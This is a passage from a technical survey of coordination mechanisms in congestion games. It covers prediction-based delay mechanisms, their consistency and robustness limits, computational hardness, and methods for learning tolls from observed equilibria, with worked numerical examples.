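On parallel machines, the forecast is a single number. In a general non-atomic game, the designer must predict how much traffic each pair of origin and destination will have. In an atomic game, the designer must predict the set of players and the routes or resource sets available to each. A city with 1,000 zones has 999,000 ordered pairs of zones, and POTENTIAL guarantees a near-optimal cost only if the forecast is right for all of them.

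Predicting the total demand correctly does not help if the predicted split between groups of jobs is wrong. Suppose two groups each have their own pair of machines with latencies x and x + 1, and the designer predicts a demand of 1 for each group. The actual demands are 1.1 and 0.9. With β = 2, the first group triggers the inflated delays and has a total cost of 1.76, while the second has a total cost of 0.735. The combined cost is 1.42 times the optimum, compared with 1.12 times without the mechanism.

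Such errors are likely to be common. With many origin-destination pairs, some will almost always have more traffic than predicted, and drivers who share links with them will also face the inflated delays. Links that have spare room because other pairs have less traffic than predicted may absorb part of the excess, but the theorems do not rely on this. Errors are a little easier to avoid in atomic games, because a prediction of which of a few known players will take part can be exactly right.

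### Computing the minimiser

The designer also has to find the assignment that minimises the inflated potential. For non-atomic games this is a convex optimisation problem, because the inflated latencies never decrease, and standard methods solve it efficiently. For atomic games, the difficulty depends on how many resources a player uses and on whether all players have the same choices. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, classified the cases for latencies that never decrease:

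| Largest number of resources per player | All players have the same choices | Players have different choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | easy |
| 2 | easy | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is "easy" if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the numbers of players and resources. An "NP-hard" problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The hardness results hold even for latencies of the form ax. They apply to POTENTIAL at every β between 1 and 2, because a game with latencies a(x + β − 1) has the inflated latencies βax.

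Job scheduling belongs to the first row, the easy case. If every job can run on every machine, all equilibria have the same potential. The designer can therefore simulate the jobs choosing machines one by one, each taking the machine with the lowest inflated delay at that point, and use the resulting loads as thresholds.

If jobs can run only on some of the machines, the designer can treat each machine as a row of numbered places, where the k-th place has weight h(k). The minimiser is then a minimum-weight matching that assigns every job to a place it is allowed to use. Because latencies never decrease with load, some minimum-weight matching fills the places on each machine in order, without gaps.

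The minimiser can also be easy to find in networks, even when routes are long. When all players travel between the same two points, a minimum-cost flow computation finds it by replacing each link with parallel copies, one for each possible user, with costs h(1), h(2) and so on.

For the hard cases, Bilò and colleagues determined how close an efficient algorithm can come to the lowest potential. They adapted an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing for minimising total delay, after showing that a game's potential equals the total delay of another game in which each latency is replaced by its average over the loads from 1 to x. The best possible factors, up to an arbitrarily small amount, are:

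| Degree of the latencies | Lowest potential | Lowest total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 15 |
| 4 | 19.54 | 52 |

The last column applies when the designer sets β = d + 1, because the inflated potential then equals the total delay. For general affine games, an efficient algorithm can guarantee only twice the optimal total delay, which is worse than the factor of 1.577 that the best equilibrium achieves without any mechanism. In the hard cases, 1-consistency therefore requires the designer to solve a problem that may be infeasible for large instances, although many practical instances may be easier.

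A designer could base the thresholds on any equilibrium of the game with inflated latencies, not only the true minimiser. It remains an equilibrium at its original cost, because a player's current delay is at most the inflated one and the player would face the inflated delay on any resource it joined. But that cost may be far from optimal. In the game with three players and six resources, all three taking their triples is an equilibrium under the inflated latencies for β = 2, and thresholds based on it would give a planned cost of 2.5 times the optimum.

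Finding even such an equilibrium can be hard. The obvious method is to simulate players who keep switching to better choices until none can improve, but this may take an enormous number of switches. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) recounts a proof that computing an equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by stepwise improvement. Other researchers extended this result to linear latencies. Players trying to reach an equilibrium by themselves face the same difficulty, so in a large atomic game they may spend a long time outside every equilibrium the guarantees cover.

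## What no prediction-based mechanism can guarantee

POTENTIAL's consistency guarantee covers only one selected equilibrium, and the delays it sets jump as soon as demand passes the forecast. In the same paper, Christodoulou and colleagues prove that both weaknesses are hard to avoid in general congestion games. A mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal under a correct forecast has no limit on its losses when the forecast is wrong. In non-atomic games, a mechanism that is optimal under a correct forecast, even in only one equilibrium, may do no better than no mechanism at all when the forecast is slightly off. The proofs use games small enough to work through by hand.

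### Removing a bad equilibrium

One example has three resources and three players. Resources A and B each have a delay equal to their number of users, and resource C has a constant delay of 0.01. Player 1 can use A or B. Player 2 can use B, or A and C together. Player 3 can use only C. The designer expects only players 1 and 2 to participate.

If the forecast is right, the best assignment puts player 1 on A and player 2 on B, for a total delay of 2. The opposite assignment, with player 1 on B and player 2 on A and C, has a total delay of 2.01. It is also an equilibrium, because switching to A would raise player 1's delay from 1 to 2, and switching to B would raise player 2's from 1.01 to 2.

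A designer who wants every equilibrium to be optimal has to eliminate the second one, and the only way is to raise the delay on C. The delay of A or B for a single user has to stay at 1, because the optimal assignment also puts one user on each. Raising their delays for two users would only make the players less willing to move. Player 2 will leave A and C only if their total delay exceeds the 2 units it would wait on B, so the delay on C must rise from 0.01 to more than 1.

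Now suppose that only player 3 comes. It waits more than 1 instead of 0.01, over 100 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as the original delay on C approaches 0, so the mechanism has no finite robustness. Player 3 can only use C, so even the best equilibrium is this bad. The designer takes this risk to remove an equilibrium that was only 0.5% worse than the optimum. POTENTIAL never inflates a constant delay, so it would leave C unchanged, and the 0.5% loss would remain possible.

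The non-atomic proof adds another group of jobs that would crowd onto A and B unless the delays there jump at loads just above the planned ones. These jumps also stabilise the swapped assignment, so the designer again has to raise the delay on C.

### Settling for nearly optimal equilibria

Christodoulou and colleagues also consider a designer who only requires every equilibrium to cost at most α times the optimum when the forecast is right. They set the delay on C just above 2α − 2, so the swapped assignment costs slightly more than 2α and the mechanism must still prevent it from being an equilibrium. They also add a fourth player, who can only use A and whom the designer does not expect.

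For α = 1.1, the original delay on C is about 0.2. The designer can now raise the delay on A slightly as well, because the total delay of the planned assignment may be up to 2.2. Player 2 waits at least 1 on B, so the delay on A for one user can be at most 1.2. The delays on A and C must still add up to at least 2, so the delay on C must be at least 0.8. If player 3 comes alone, it waits at least four times as long as it should.

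The robustness of any such mechanism is at least (3 − 2α)/(2α − 2) for α up to about 1.21. For α between about 1.21 and 1.28, the bound is 2/(2α − 1), which comes from splitting the increase between A and C so that players 3 and 4 lose equally.

| Every equilibrium within this factor when the forecast is right | Robustness at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | unbounded |
| 1.01 | 49 |
| 1.05 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 4 |
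| 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 |

Without any mechanism, every equilibrium of an atomic game with affine latencies has total latency at most 2.5 times the optimum. The lower bound exceeds 2.5 when α is below 8/7, or about 1.14, so a mechanism that keeps every equilibrium within such a factor of the optimum when the prediction is correct has a worse worst case than no mechanism at all. The bound falls quickly as α grows, and above 1.28 the construction gives no information. It does not rule out a mechanism that keeps every equilibrium within 1.3 times the optimum when the prediction is correct and is also fairly robust, but nobody has exhibited one.

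### Why parallel machines escape

On parallel machines, MINCHARGE makes every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is correct, and for affine latencies its equilibria are never worse than twice the optimum, whatever the forecast. The difference is due to resource C, which has almost no latency when empty. The planner still leaves it empty because using C also requires using A.

Parallel machines have no such bundles, so any machine that the plan leaves empty is slow enough that jobs avoid it without intervention from the mechanism. The characterisation of 1-consistent mechanisms by Christodoulou and colleagues therefore sets conditions only on the machines in use.

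Swapping two jobs doesn't change the total delay there either, because all jobs choose from the same machines and the total depends only on the loads. Since delays are strictly increasing, every equilibrium has the same loads. In the three-player game, by contrast, the good and bad equilibria put the same loads on A and B and differ only in who uses which.

### When slightly more work arrives than forecast

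In non-atomic games, no 1-consistent mechanism can guarantee even one equilibrium that stays good when the forecast is slightly off.

Christodoulou and colleagues prove this with two groups of jobs and two shared links, A and B, whose delays equal their loads. Every job in group 1 uses A plus either B or a private link with a constant delay of 1. Every job in group 2 uses B plus either A or its own private link, also with a constant delay of 1. The forecast is half a unit of work from each group.

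In the best assignment, both groups use their private links. The loads on A and B are 0.5, every job waits 1.5, and the total is 1.5. Selfish jobs all take A and B instead and wait 2 each. This is 4/3 of the optimum, the worst ratio possible for affine latencies.

To keep the jobs in the best assignment, the designer must stop group 2 from switching from its private link, with delay 1, to link A, with delay 0.5. The delay on A must therefore be at least 1 at every load above 0.5, and by symmetry so must the delay on B. This works perfectly if the forecast is right.

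If each group brings 0.505 instead of 0.5, all of group 1 must still use A and all of group 2 must still use B, so both links pass their thresholds whatever the jobs choose. Every job then waits at least 1 on its own group's link and at least 1 more on its second link. The total is at least 2.02, while the optimum is about 1.52. The ratio of 1.33 is the same as with no mechanism, and an excess of one job in a million has practically the same effect as an excess of 1%. On parallel machines, the ERRORTOLERANT mechanism avoids such a jump by sending the excess to the slowest machine in the plan, which has no threshold, but here the excess cannot avoid the two links.

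The limit is somewhat weaker when all jobs have the same choices. Suppose one unit of work can use A with a constant link of delay 1, B with another constant link of delay 1, or A and B together. The optimum again splits the work evenly between the two constant links, for a total delay of 1.5, while selfish jobs all use A and B together, for a total delay of 2. A 1-consistent mechanism must again raise the delays on A and B to at least 1 at loads above 0.5.

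Every job uses A or B, so if more than one unit arrives, at least one of these links exceeds its threshold, though the other need not. The total wait is lowest when just over half the jobs use A and wait 2, while the rest use B below its threshold and wait 1.5. This total is 1.75, which is 7/6 of the optimum, and no 1-consistent mechanism can bring it lower. Raising both delays to exactly 1 achieves this total, so in this game, even after a small error, a mechanism can still remove half of the excess waiting caused by selfish choices.

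The same figure of 7/6 holds for road-like networks with several pairs of origins and destinations. The proof uses Braess's network, which has two routes joined by a shortcut with zero delay. The upper route starts with a link whose delay equals its load and ends with a link whose delay is always 1. The lower route has the two kinds of link in the opposite order. One unit of traffic crosses the whole network, and a second unit, with its own origin and destination, uses only the shortcut.

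The designer can't close the shortcut because of the second unit, and the shortcut must have no delay at its planned load of 1. If the designer makes its delay jump to 1 above that load and slightly more local traffic arrives, everyone on the shortcut waits 1. The total then rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which is 5/3 of the optimum. Putting the jumps on the two load-dependent links is better, but again gives a ratio of 7/6.

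### One origin and one destination

If all traffic shares one origin and one destination, the shortcut carries no local traffic and the designer can close it. Christodoulou and colleagues use this to build a 1-consistent mechanism that also tolerates errors, for any network of this kind. It extends the ERRORTOLERANT idea from machines to whole paths:

1. Find the optimal flow for the predicted demand.
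2. Among the paths made up of links that this flow uses, pick the one with the longest delay.
3. Give every link a limit equal to its planned load. On the chosen path, add the error limit η̄, the largest excess that the designer wants to tolerate.
4. Above its limit, raise each link's delay to at least W, where W is no less than the delay of the chosen path when it carries the whole tolerated excess.

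When demand exceeds the forecast by at most η̄, sending all the excess along the chosen path is an equilibrium. The extra traffic slows the path that was already slowest, so it remains the slowest. No traveller has a reason to switch. If a new route includes a link off the chosen path that the traveller does not already use, that link is at its limit, and joining it would mean a delay of at least W, which is no less than the delay on any path in use. Otherwise the new route differs from the old one only by using stretches of the chosen path, which are at least as slow as the links they would replace.

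When demand is below the forecast, the limits work like fixed capacities, and the cost of the equilibrium changes continuously with demand.

On Braess's network with a forecast of 1, both routes have a planned delay of 1.5, so either can be the chosen path. Suppose the designer picks the upper route, sets an error limit of 0.2, and sets W to its minimum of 1.7. The two upper links then have a limit of 0.7, the two lower links have a limit of 0.5, and the shortcut has a limit of 0.

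| Demand | Ratio with the mechanism | Ratio without a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.004 | 1.246 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 1.1 | 1.003 | 1.290 |
| 1.2 | 1.010 | 1.250 |
| just above 1.2 | up to 2.125 | 1.250 |

Near the forecast, the mechanism removes almost all the inefficiency. But just beyond the error limit, the ratio can rise suddenly above 2, because a route has two links and each can jump to 1.7.

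The first row shows a more basic problem. At low demand the shortcut is the best route, since the load-dependent links are almost empty, but the mechanism keeps it closed. For any demand r up to 0.5, the ratio is (1 + r/2)/(2r), which is about 50 at r = 0.01 and grows without bound as r approaches 0. The theorem gives no robustness guarantee, and this network shows that the mechanism has none. On parallel machines, however, a forecast that is too high never gives a worse result than no mechanism, and the error-tolerant version has a finite guarantee at every demand.

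No other design can avoid the problem on Braess's network. The planned assignment is an equilibrium only if a traveller who leaves the lower route's constant link, with delay 1, for the shortcut and the first upper link would wait at least 1 there. The same condition holds for a traveller who leaves the upper route's constant link. The designer can meet these conditions in two ways:

- Give the shortcut some positive delay from the very first traveller. Then the ratio is unbounded at low demand, however small that delay is, because the optimal delay per traveller tends to 0.
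- Let the shortcut's delay start at 0. Then the delays on both load-dependent links must jump to at least 1 above a load of 0.5. Any excess traffic has to use one of these links, so the ratio just above the forecast is at least 7/6, by the same calculation as in the game where all jobs have the same choices.

A 1-consistent mechanism on this network can therefore have finite robustness or a ratio that stays near 1 under small errors, but not both. The shortcut corresponds to resource C in the three-player game: it has almost no delay when empty, and the plan leaves it empty.

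### The same problem outside scheduling

Researchers who study online algorithms call this kind of fragility brittleness. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* defines an algorithm as brittle if arbitrarily small prediction errors push its worst-case ratio to its robustness bound.

In one-way trading, a trader exchanges dollars for euros bit by bit as the rate changes, with a forecast of the highest rate to come. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, by Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, proves that every algorithm with the best possible consistency for a given robustness is brittle in this problem. Such an algorithm holds back as much money as possible for the predicted peak and exchanges only enough beforehand to keep the robustness guarantee. If the rate peaks just below the forecast, the trader ends up with only the minimum that the guarantee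 requires, and the competitive ratio equals the robustness bound.

Their remedy is a profile, in which the user sets the worst acceptable ratio for each range of possible peaks. An algorithm checks whether any trading strategy satisfies the profile and, if so, finds one. In one experiment, they simulated rates between 1 and 100, with a robustness of 4 and a profile that protected against errors of up to 10%. The resulting strategy did 20% to 50% better than the brittle one when the peak was below the forecast, and 10% to 20% worse when it was above.

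One-max search is one-way trading with the added restriction that the trader must sell everything at a single price, but here brittleness is avoidable. An earlier algorithm with the best trade-off between consistency and robustness accepts the first price above a threshold that jumps at one particular value of the forecast. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, found all the thresholds that achieve the best trade-off, including a continuous one. If prices lie between 1 and 100 and the trader wants at least 2% of the highest price whatever happens, the best possible guarantee under a perfect forecast is 50%. When the forecast is 5% too low or too high, the algorithm with the continuous threshold still guarantees about 39%, whereas the earlier one can fall to 2%.

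According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, ski rental algorithms with the same optimal trade-off can also differ in how gradually they degrade as the forecast gets worse, though the most gradual do worse on average when the forecast usually points to the right decision.

Requiring optimality leaves some choice for parallel machines, because a 1-consistent mechanism can set the delay above a threshold arbitrarily high, and a higher jump leaves more room for error. In the game with two groups, raising the jumps further cannot help, since both groups have to cross them. The loss of performance there is milder than brittleness in the strict sense, because the proof only shows that the ratio returns to the 4/3 that selfish jobs reach anyway. Some mechanisms can do worse, such as POTENTIAL with full trust, whose ratio can exceed 4/3 on two machines.

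### What the proofs assume

The results on small errors apply only to mechanisms that are exactly optimal when the forecast is right. In the game with two groups, the designer could plan for higher demand than forecast by letting the delays on A and B jump to just over 1 at a load of 0.55 instead of 0.5. If the forecast of 0.5 per group is right, a few jobs from each group use the other group's link, and the total is 1.505 instead of 1.5, an increase of 0.3%. But the ratio then stays close to 1 until demand is 10% above the forecast, where the assignment is optimal. Just beyond that point, the ratio jumps to 1.29, which is what selfish jobs would reach without a mechanism. Christodoulou and colleagues prove no lower bound for mechanisms that are only nearly 1-consistent under small errors, so the 4/3 limit may be due more to requiring exact optimality than to relying on forecasts in general.

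A second assumption is that the designer can only increase delays and that the increases count in full. Suppose instead that the designer charges a toll of 0.5 on A and on B and returns the money. A job in group 1 compares a delay of 1 on its private link with the load on B plus 0.5, so it prefers B only when the load there is below 0.5. This gives the optimal assignment at every demand without a forecast. If the toll is a delay, each job has a delay of 2 under the same assignment at the predicted demand, which removes the advantage.

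Returning the toll money also solves the three-player game, because player 3 would pay a toll for C but lose no time. Lowering a delay would solve it too. If two users of B waited just over 1 instead of 2, player 2 would leave A and C for B, and the bad equilibrium would disappear without any change to C. A designer can rarely do this where delays are physical.

The results on small errors also require delays that never fall as load grows. In the game with two groups, suppose the delays on A and B are just over 1 for loads between 0.5 and 0.505, return to their original values from 0.505 to 0.51, and are just over 1 again beyond that. The planned assignment is still an equilibrium at its original cost. If slightly more work arrives than forecast, there is an equilibrium with a load of exactly 0.51 on both links, and its cost is about 0.01% above the optimum. The 4/3 limit rules out even a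 single good equilibrium, so it fails without this assumption.

Such a design would be hard to rely on, though, because the jobs could also settle in the slow band just above 0.5, where everyone waits about 2 and no job could escape by moving alone. A large enough group would have to join the crowded links at the same time to make them faster. The three-player proof does not need the assumption, since it uses only the fact that two users of A or B wait at least 2.

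## Learning the right charges from observed behaviour

In the mechanisms with predictions, the designer sets the delays once, using a demand forecast from elsewhere and exact knowledge of every latency function. If similar jobs return every day, a designer can instead set charges, observe where the jobs settle, and adjust the charges for the next day.

Research on this approach mostly uses tolls paid in money and leaves them out of the total delay, which makes the task easier.

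### Steering jobs to a chosen assignment

In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) consider a designer who knows the network, the demand and the load that each link should carry, but none of the latencies. The target loads might keep traffic away from schools and hospitals. In each round, the designer sets a toll on every link and sees the resulting equilibrium loads, but not the delays.

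With two machines, only the difference between the tolls matters, so a binary search is enough to find it. Suppose the latencies are again x and x + 1, the demand is 1, the target load for machine 1 is 0.75, and the designer expects the right toll on machine 1 to lie between 0 and 3. A toll of 1.5 gives a load of 0.25, which is too low, so the designer tries 0.75. The load is then 0.625, which is still too low. The next toll, 0.375, gives 0.8125, which is too high. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds find the toll to within 0.003.

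A designer who knows the latencies are affine can stop after the first two rounds, because the load is a linear function of the toll as long as both machines stay in use. The line through the first two observations reaches a load of 0.75 at a toll of exactly 0.5.

In a larger network, a toll on one link shifts traffic on many others. Bhaskar and colleagues handle this with the ellipsoid method, a standard technique for finding a point that satisfies many linear inequalities. For affine latencies there are three unknown numbers per link: the slope, the delay at zero load and the right toll. The designer starts with a region that must contain the true values, takes its centre as a guess, and sets the guessed tolls. If the target loads appear, the search is over. If they do not, the guess is wrong in one of two ways:

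- The guessed latencies and tolls would not make the target an equilibrium. Some route in use under the target then costs more than an alternative according to the guess, which cannot happen with the true values.
- The guess does make the target an equilibrium, but the jobs settled elsewhere. Under the guessed latencies, some route that the jobs chose costs more than an alternative, which cannot happen with the true latencies.

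Suppose the designer guesses that both machines have latency x, and that a toll of 0.5 on machine 2 will therefore produce loads of 0.75 and 0.25. Instead, all the jobs go to machine 1. This contradicts the guess, under which jobs on machine 1 would face a delay of 1 when they could switch to machine 2, where the delay would be 0 and the toll 0.5. The designer learns that the true delay of machine 1 at full load is at most 0.5 more than the true delay of machine 2 when empty. They then discard every guess that violates this inequality and enclose the rest of the region in a smaller ellipsoid.

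The method can succeed without finding the latencies. If a single link joins the origin to the destination, it carries the whole demand whatever its latency is, so the designer cannot learn the latency by changing the toll, but does not need a toll either. For polynomial latencies, Bhaskar and colleagues assume that the designer observes only approximate equilibria, and the method then brings the flow on every link close to its target.

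The number of rounds depends on the network, where m is the number of links:

| Network | Latencies | Rounds, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| General, many origins and destinations | affine or polynomial | polynomial in the size of the input |
| General, one origin and destination | affine | m² |
| Series-parallel | affine | m |

The series-parallel method runs a binary search for each place where two parts of the network join in parallel. The number of rounds it uses is close to the best possible, because even parallel links with affine latencies can require a number of rounds proportional to m.

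Bhaskar and colleagues also study a designer who routes part of the traffic directly and charges nothing. On series-parallel networks with one origin and destination, the designer needs at most m rounds to find the smallest amount of traffic it must route to produce the target. In general networks, it can take exponentially many rounds to learn the latencies well enough to predict the effect of every such routing.

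### Finding the best loads as well

A designer who does not know the latencies usually does not know which loads minimise the total delay. In *Watch and Learn*, Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) also search for these loads. Their designer observes both the loads and the total delay in each round.

Total delay is not a convex function of the tolls, so a search that adjusts the tolls directly to reduce it can get stuck. Roth and colleagues search over loads instead, because total delay is a convex function of the loads when the latencies are convex and increasing. An outer procedure proposes target loads, an inner one finds tolls that produce them, and the total delay measured at those loads guides the next proposal.

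The inner procedure raises the toll on each link in proportion to how far its load exceeds the target, and lowers it when the load is below the target. On the two machines, with a target of 0.75 and a step size of 1, the toll on machine 1 goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the error in the load halves each time. The version with a proven bound takes much smaller steps and averages the tolls. It needs on the order of m³/(ε⁴σ²) rounds to bring the loads within ε of the target, where σ is the smallest slope of any latency function.

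The latencies need not follow a particular formula, and the jobs need to reach equilibrium only approximately. However, the bound on the number of rounds for the whole search is very large. It is of order m^11.5/α⁴ up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of links and α is the permitted excess in total delay. For ten links and α = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Without noise, a different inner procedure makes the dependence on α only logarithmic.

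### Learning a toll for every load

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) uses tolls that vary with the load. The ideal toll at load x is the marginal-cost toll, xℓ′(x), where ℓ is the link's delay function. The designer sees the load and the delay on every link, but only at equilibrium.

The algorithm estimates the slope ℓ′ from the delays observed at two slightly different loads. If machine 1 has a delay of 0.80 at a load of 0.80 and a delay of 0.79 at a load of 0.79, its slope is about 1, so the toll at a load of 0.80 should be about 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. The algorithm estimates such tolls at evenly spaced loads and draws straight lines between them.

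It is difficult to move the equilibrium by only a small amount, because a slight change in a toll might redirect a lot of traffic or none. Cui and colleagues prevent large shifts by making every toll rise with load at or above some minimum rate. To ensure that some traffic moves, they adjust the tolls until some jobs are indifferent between their current route and an unused one, then add a tiny further change.

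Each round adds one new point to the toll schedule of some link, so the number of points limits the number of rounds. With total demand and the largest delay both scaled to 1, the algorithm gets within α of the lowest total delay after at most 12βm²/α rounds, where m is the number of links and β limits how steep the latencies are and how sharply they bend. For ten links, β = 1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 24,000 rounds, each with up to two sets of tolls. If drivers needed a day to settle after every change, this could take up to about 130 years. Cui and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound in general, although an easy network may need far fewer rounds.

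### What the learning methods assume

| Method | Latencies | Demand | What the designer observes before the final charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINCHARGE, ERRORTOLERANT, POTENTIAL | known | forecast, possibly wrong | nothing |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | unknown | known and fixed | loads |
| Roth and colleagues | unknown | known and fixed | loads and total delay |
| Cui and colleagues | unknown | known and fixed | load and delay on each link |

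A forecast helps when the designer knows the machines but not how much work will arrive, while learning from equilibria helps when the same work arrives every day on machines or roads that nobody has measured.

A change in demand during the search can mislead the designer. Suppose that only 0.8 units of work arrive on the day the binary search tries its third toll, 0.375. The load on machine 1 is then 0.7125 instead of 0.8125, and the designer wrongly concludes that the toll is too high. The search never again tries anything above 0.375, although the right toll is 0.5. The resulting increase in total delay is small here, about 0.9%. The update rule of Roth and colleagues would recover, because later rounds push the toll back up.

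Demand can also change after the search. Suppose it doubles from 1 to 2. The toll of 0.5 is still optimal, because these two machines belong to the class for which a single toll is optimal at every demand. It would therefore be better to keep the old toll than the old target. Continuing to steer machine 1 towards its target of 0.75 would raise the toll to 1.5 and the total delay to 3.375, compared with 3 with no toll and 2.875 at the optimum.

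On other networks, the toll itself goes out of date. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) bounds the extra cost in terms of the distance between the toll in force and the ideal one. It also proposes a toll based on the shape of the network rather than on demand. The pattern of this toll has to match the ideal one closely. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, even the best scaling leaves an error 44% as large as the ideal toll.

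The learning methods also need the jobs to settle again after every change in the charges, while a one-shot mechanism needs this only once. Cui and colleagues list dropping this assumption as future work. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) studies an adaptive scheme for travellers who change routes gradually. The planner sees only the total traffic on each link, but knows how travellers' values of time are distributed. Building on work by William Sandholm, the planner charges each traveller for the congestion they cause at the current loads, and updates the charge as the loads change.

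If all the jobs start on machine 1 in the two-machine example with a demand of 1, each faces a delay of 1 plus a toll of 1, compared with a total of 1 on machine 2. Jobs gradually move to machine 2 until the loads are optimal. The planner needs to know how steeply delay rises with load, but doesn't need to forecast the demand.

Travellers may not know the delays either. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), they learn about routes only from their own trips. For affine average delays, fixed tolls that are optimal at the ordinary equilibrium become efficient in the limit as travellers give more weight to future trips. In a two-route example, the optimal fixed toll cuts expected travel time by 12.5%, from 1/2 to 7/16.

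These results do not carry over directly to coordination mechanisms, where added delays count in full towards the total delay. A designer would have to learn where to put a jump. On the two machines, this would be easy if demand stayed at 1. Capping machine 1 at 0.7 or at 0.8 gives the same total delay, 0.88. When latencies are affine, the total delay is a quadratic function of the cap, so the best cap is halfway between these two, at 0.75. The designer would still need a forecast for days when demand might differ.

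### Experiments

The largest measured reduction in these papers comes from a simulated road network with severe congestion in its centre. *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) describes a simulator that calculates how total travel time would respond to a small change in each toll. An optimiser used this to adjust the tolls over 10,000 runs, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Total travel time fell by 54.5%, from 1,120,100 to 509,743 vehicle-hours. The average toll per link was worth about five minutes of travel time, or roughly 2 US dollars.

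With affine latencies, the saving could not exceed 25%, because total latency under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the optimum. The congestion in the simulation is evidently more severe than such latencies can describe. However, the 54.5% saving was measured on the same traffic that the optimiser could replay thousands of times, so it does not show how the tolls would perform on a day with different demand.

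Cui and colleagues tested their algorithm on two-link networks, where one link has a constant latency and the other has latency xᵖ. In their plots, the total delay quickly approaches the optimum for several values of the constant and of p. The learned tolls are accurate only near the loads that occurred, so after a large change in demand the designer would have to learn tolls for the new loads.

None of these experiments involves a mechanism with a worst-case guarantee against wrong forecasts. Christodoulou and colleagues prove theorems about MINCHARGE, ERRORTOLERANT and POTENTIAL but do not test them on real or simulated traffic. A useful test would include days when demand slightly exceeds the forecast, because MINCHARGE does worst on those days.

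### How accurate are the forecasts?

Christodoulou and colleagues cite a 2015 study on predicting traffic from historical data as evidence that forecasts can be good enough, but they give no error figures. Even an average error would not show this, because ERRORTOLERANT depends on how often demand exceeds its limit, and POTENTIAL depends on the errors for individual origin-destination pairs.

Percentage errors tend to be larger for individual pairs. Suppose people decide independently whether to travel, and a forecaster knows the expected number of trips exactly. If that number is 100, the actual number will typically differ from it by about 10, or 10%. If it is a million, the typical difference is about 1,000, or 0.1%. Weather and public events affect many travellers at once, so real errors can be much larger.

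With a million independent users and a typical error of 1,000, the guarantee for the cost-sharing mechanism of Gkatzelis and colleagues is about 4,000. So even knowing the expected number of users exactly gives a guarantee of order √n for n users. A protocol without any forecast might conceivably match that.
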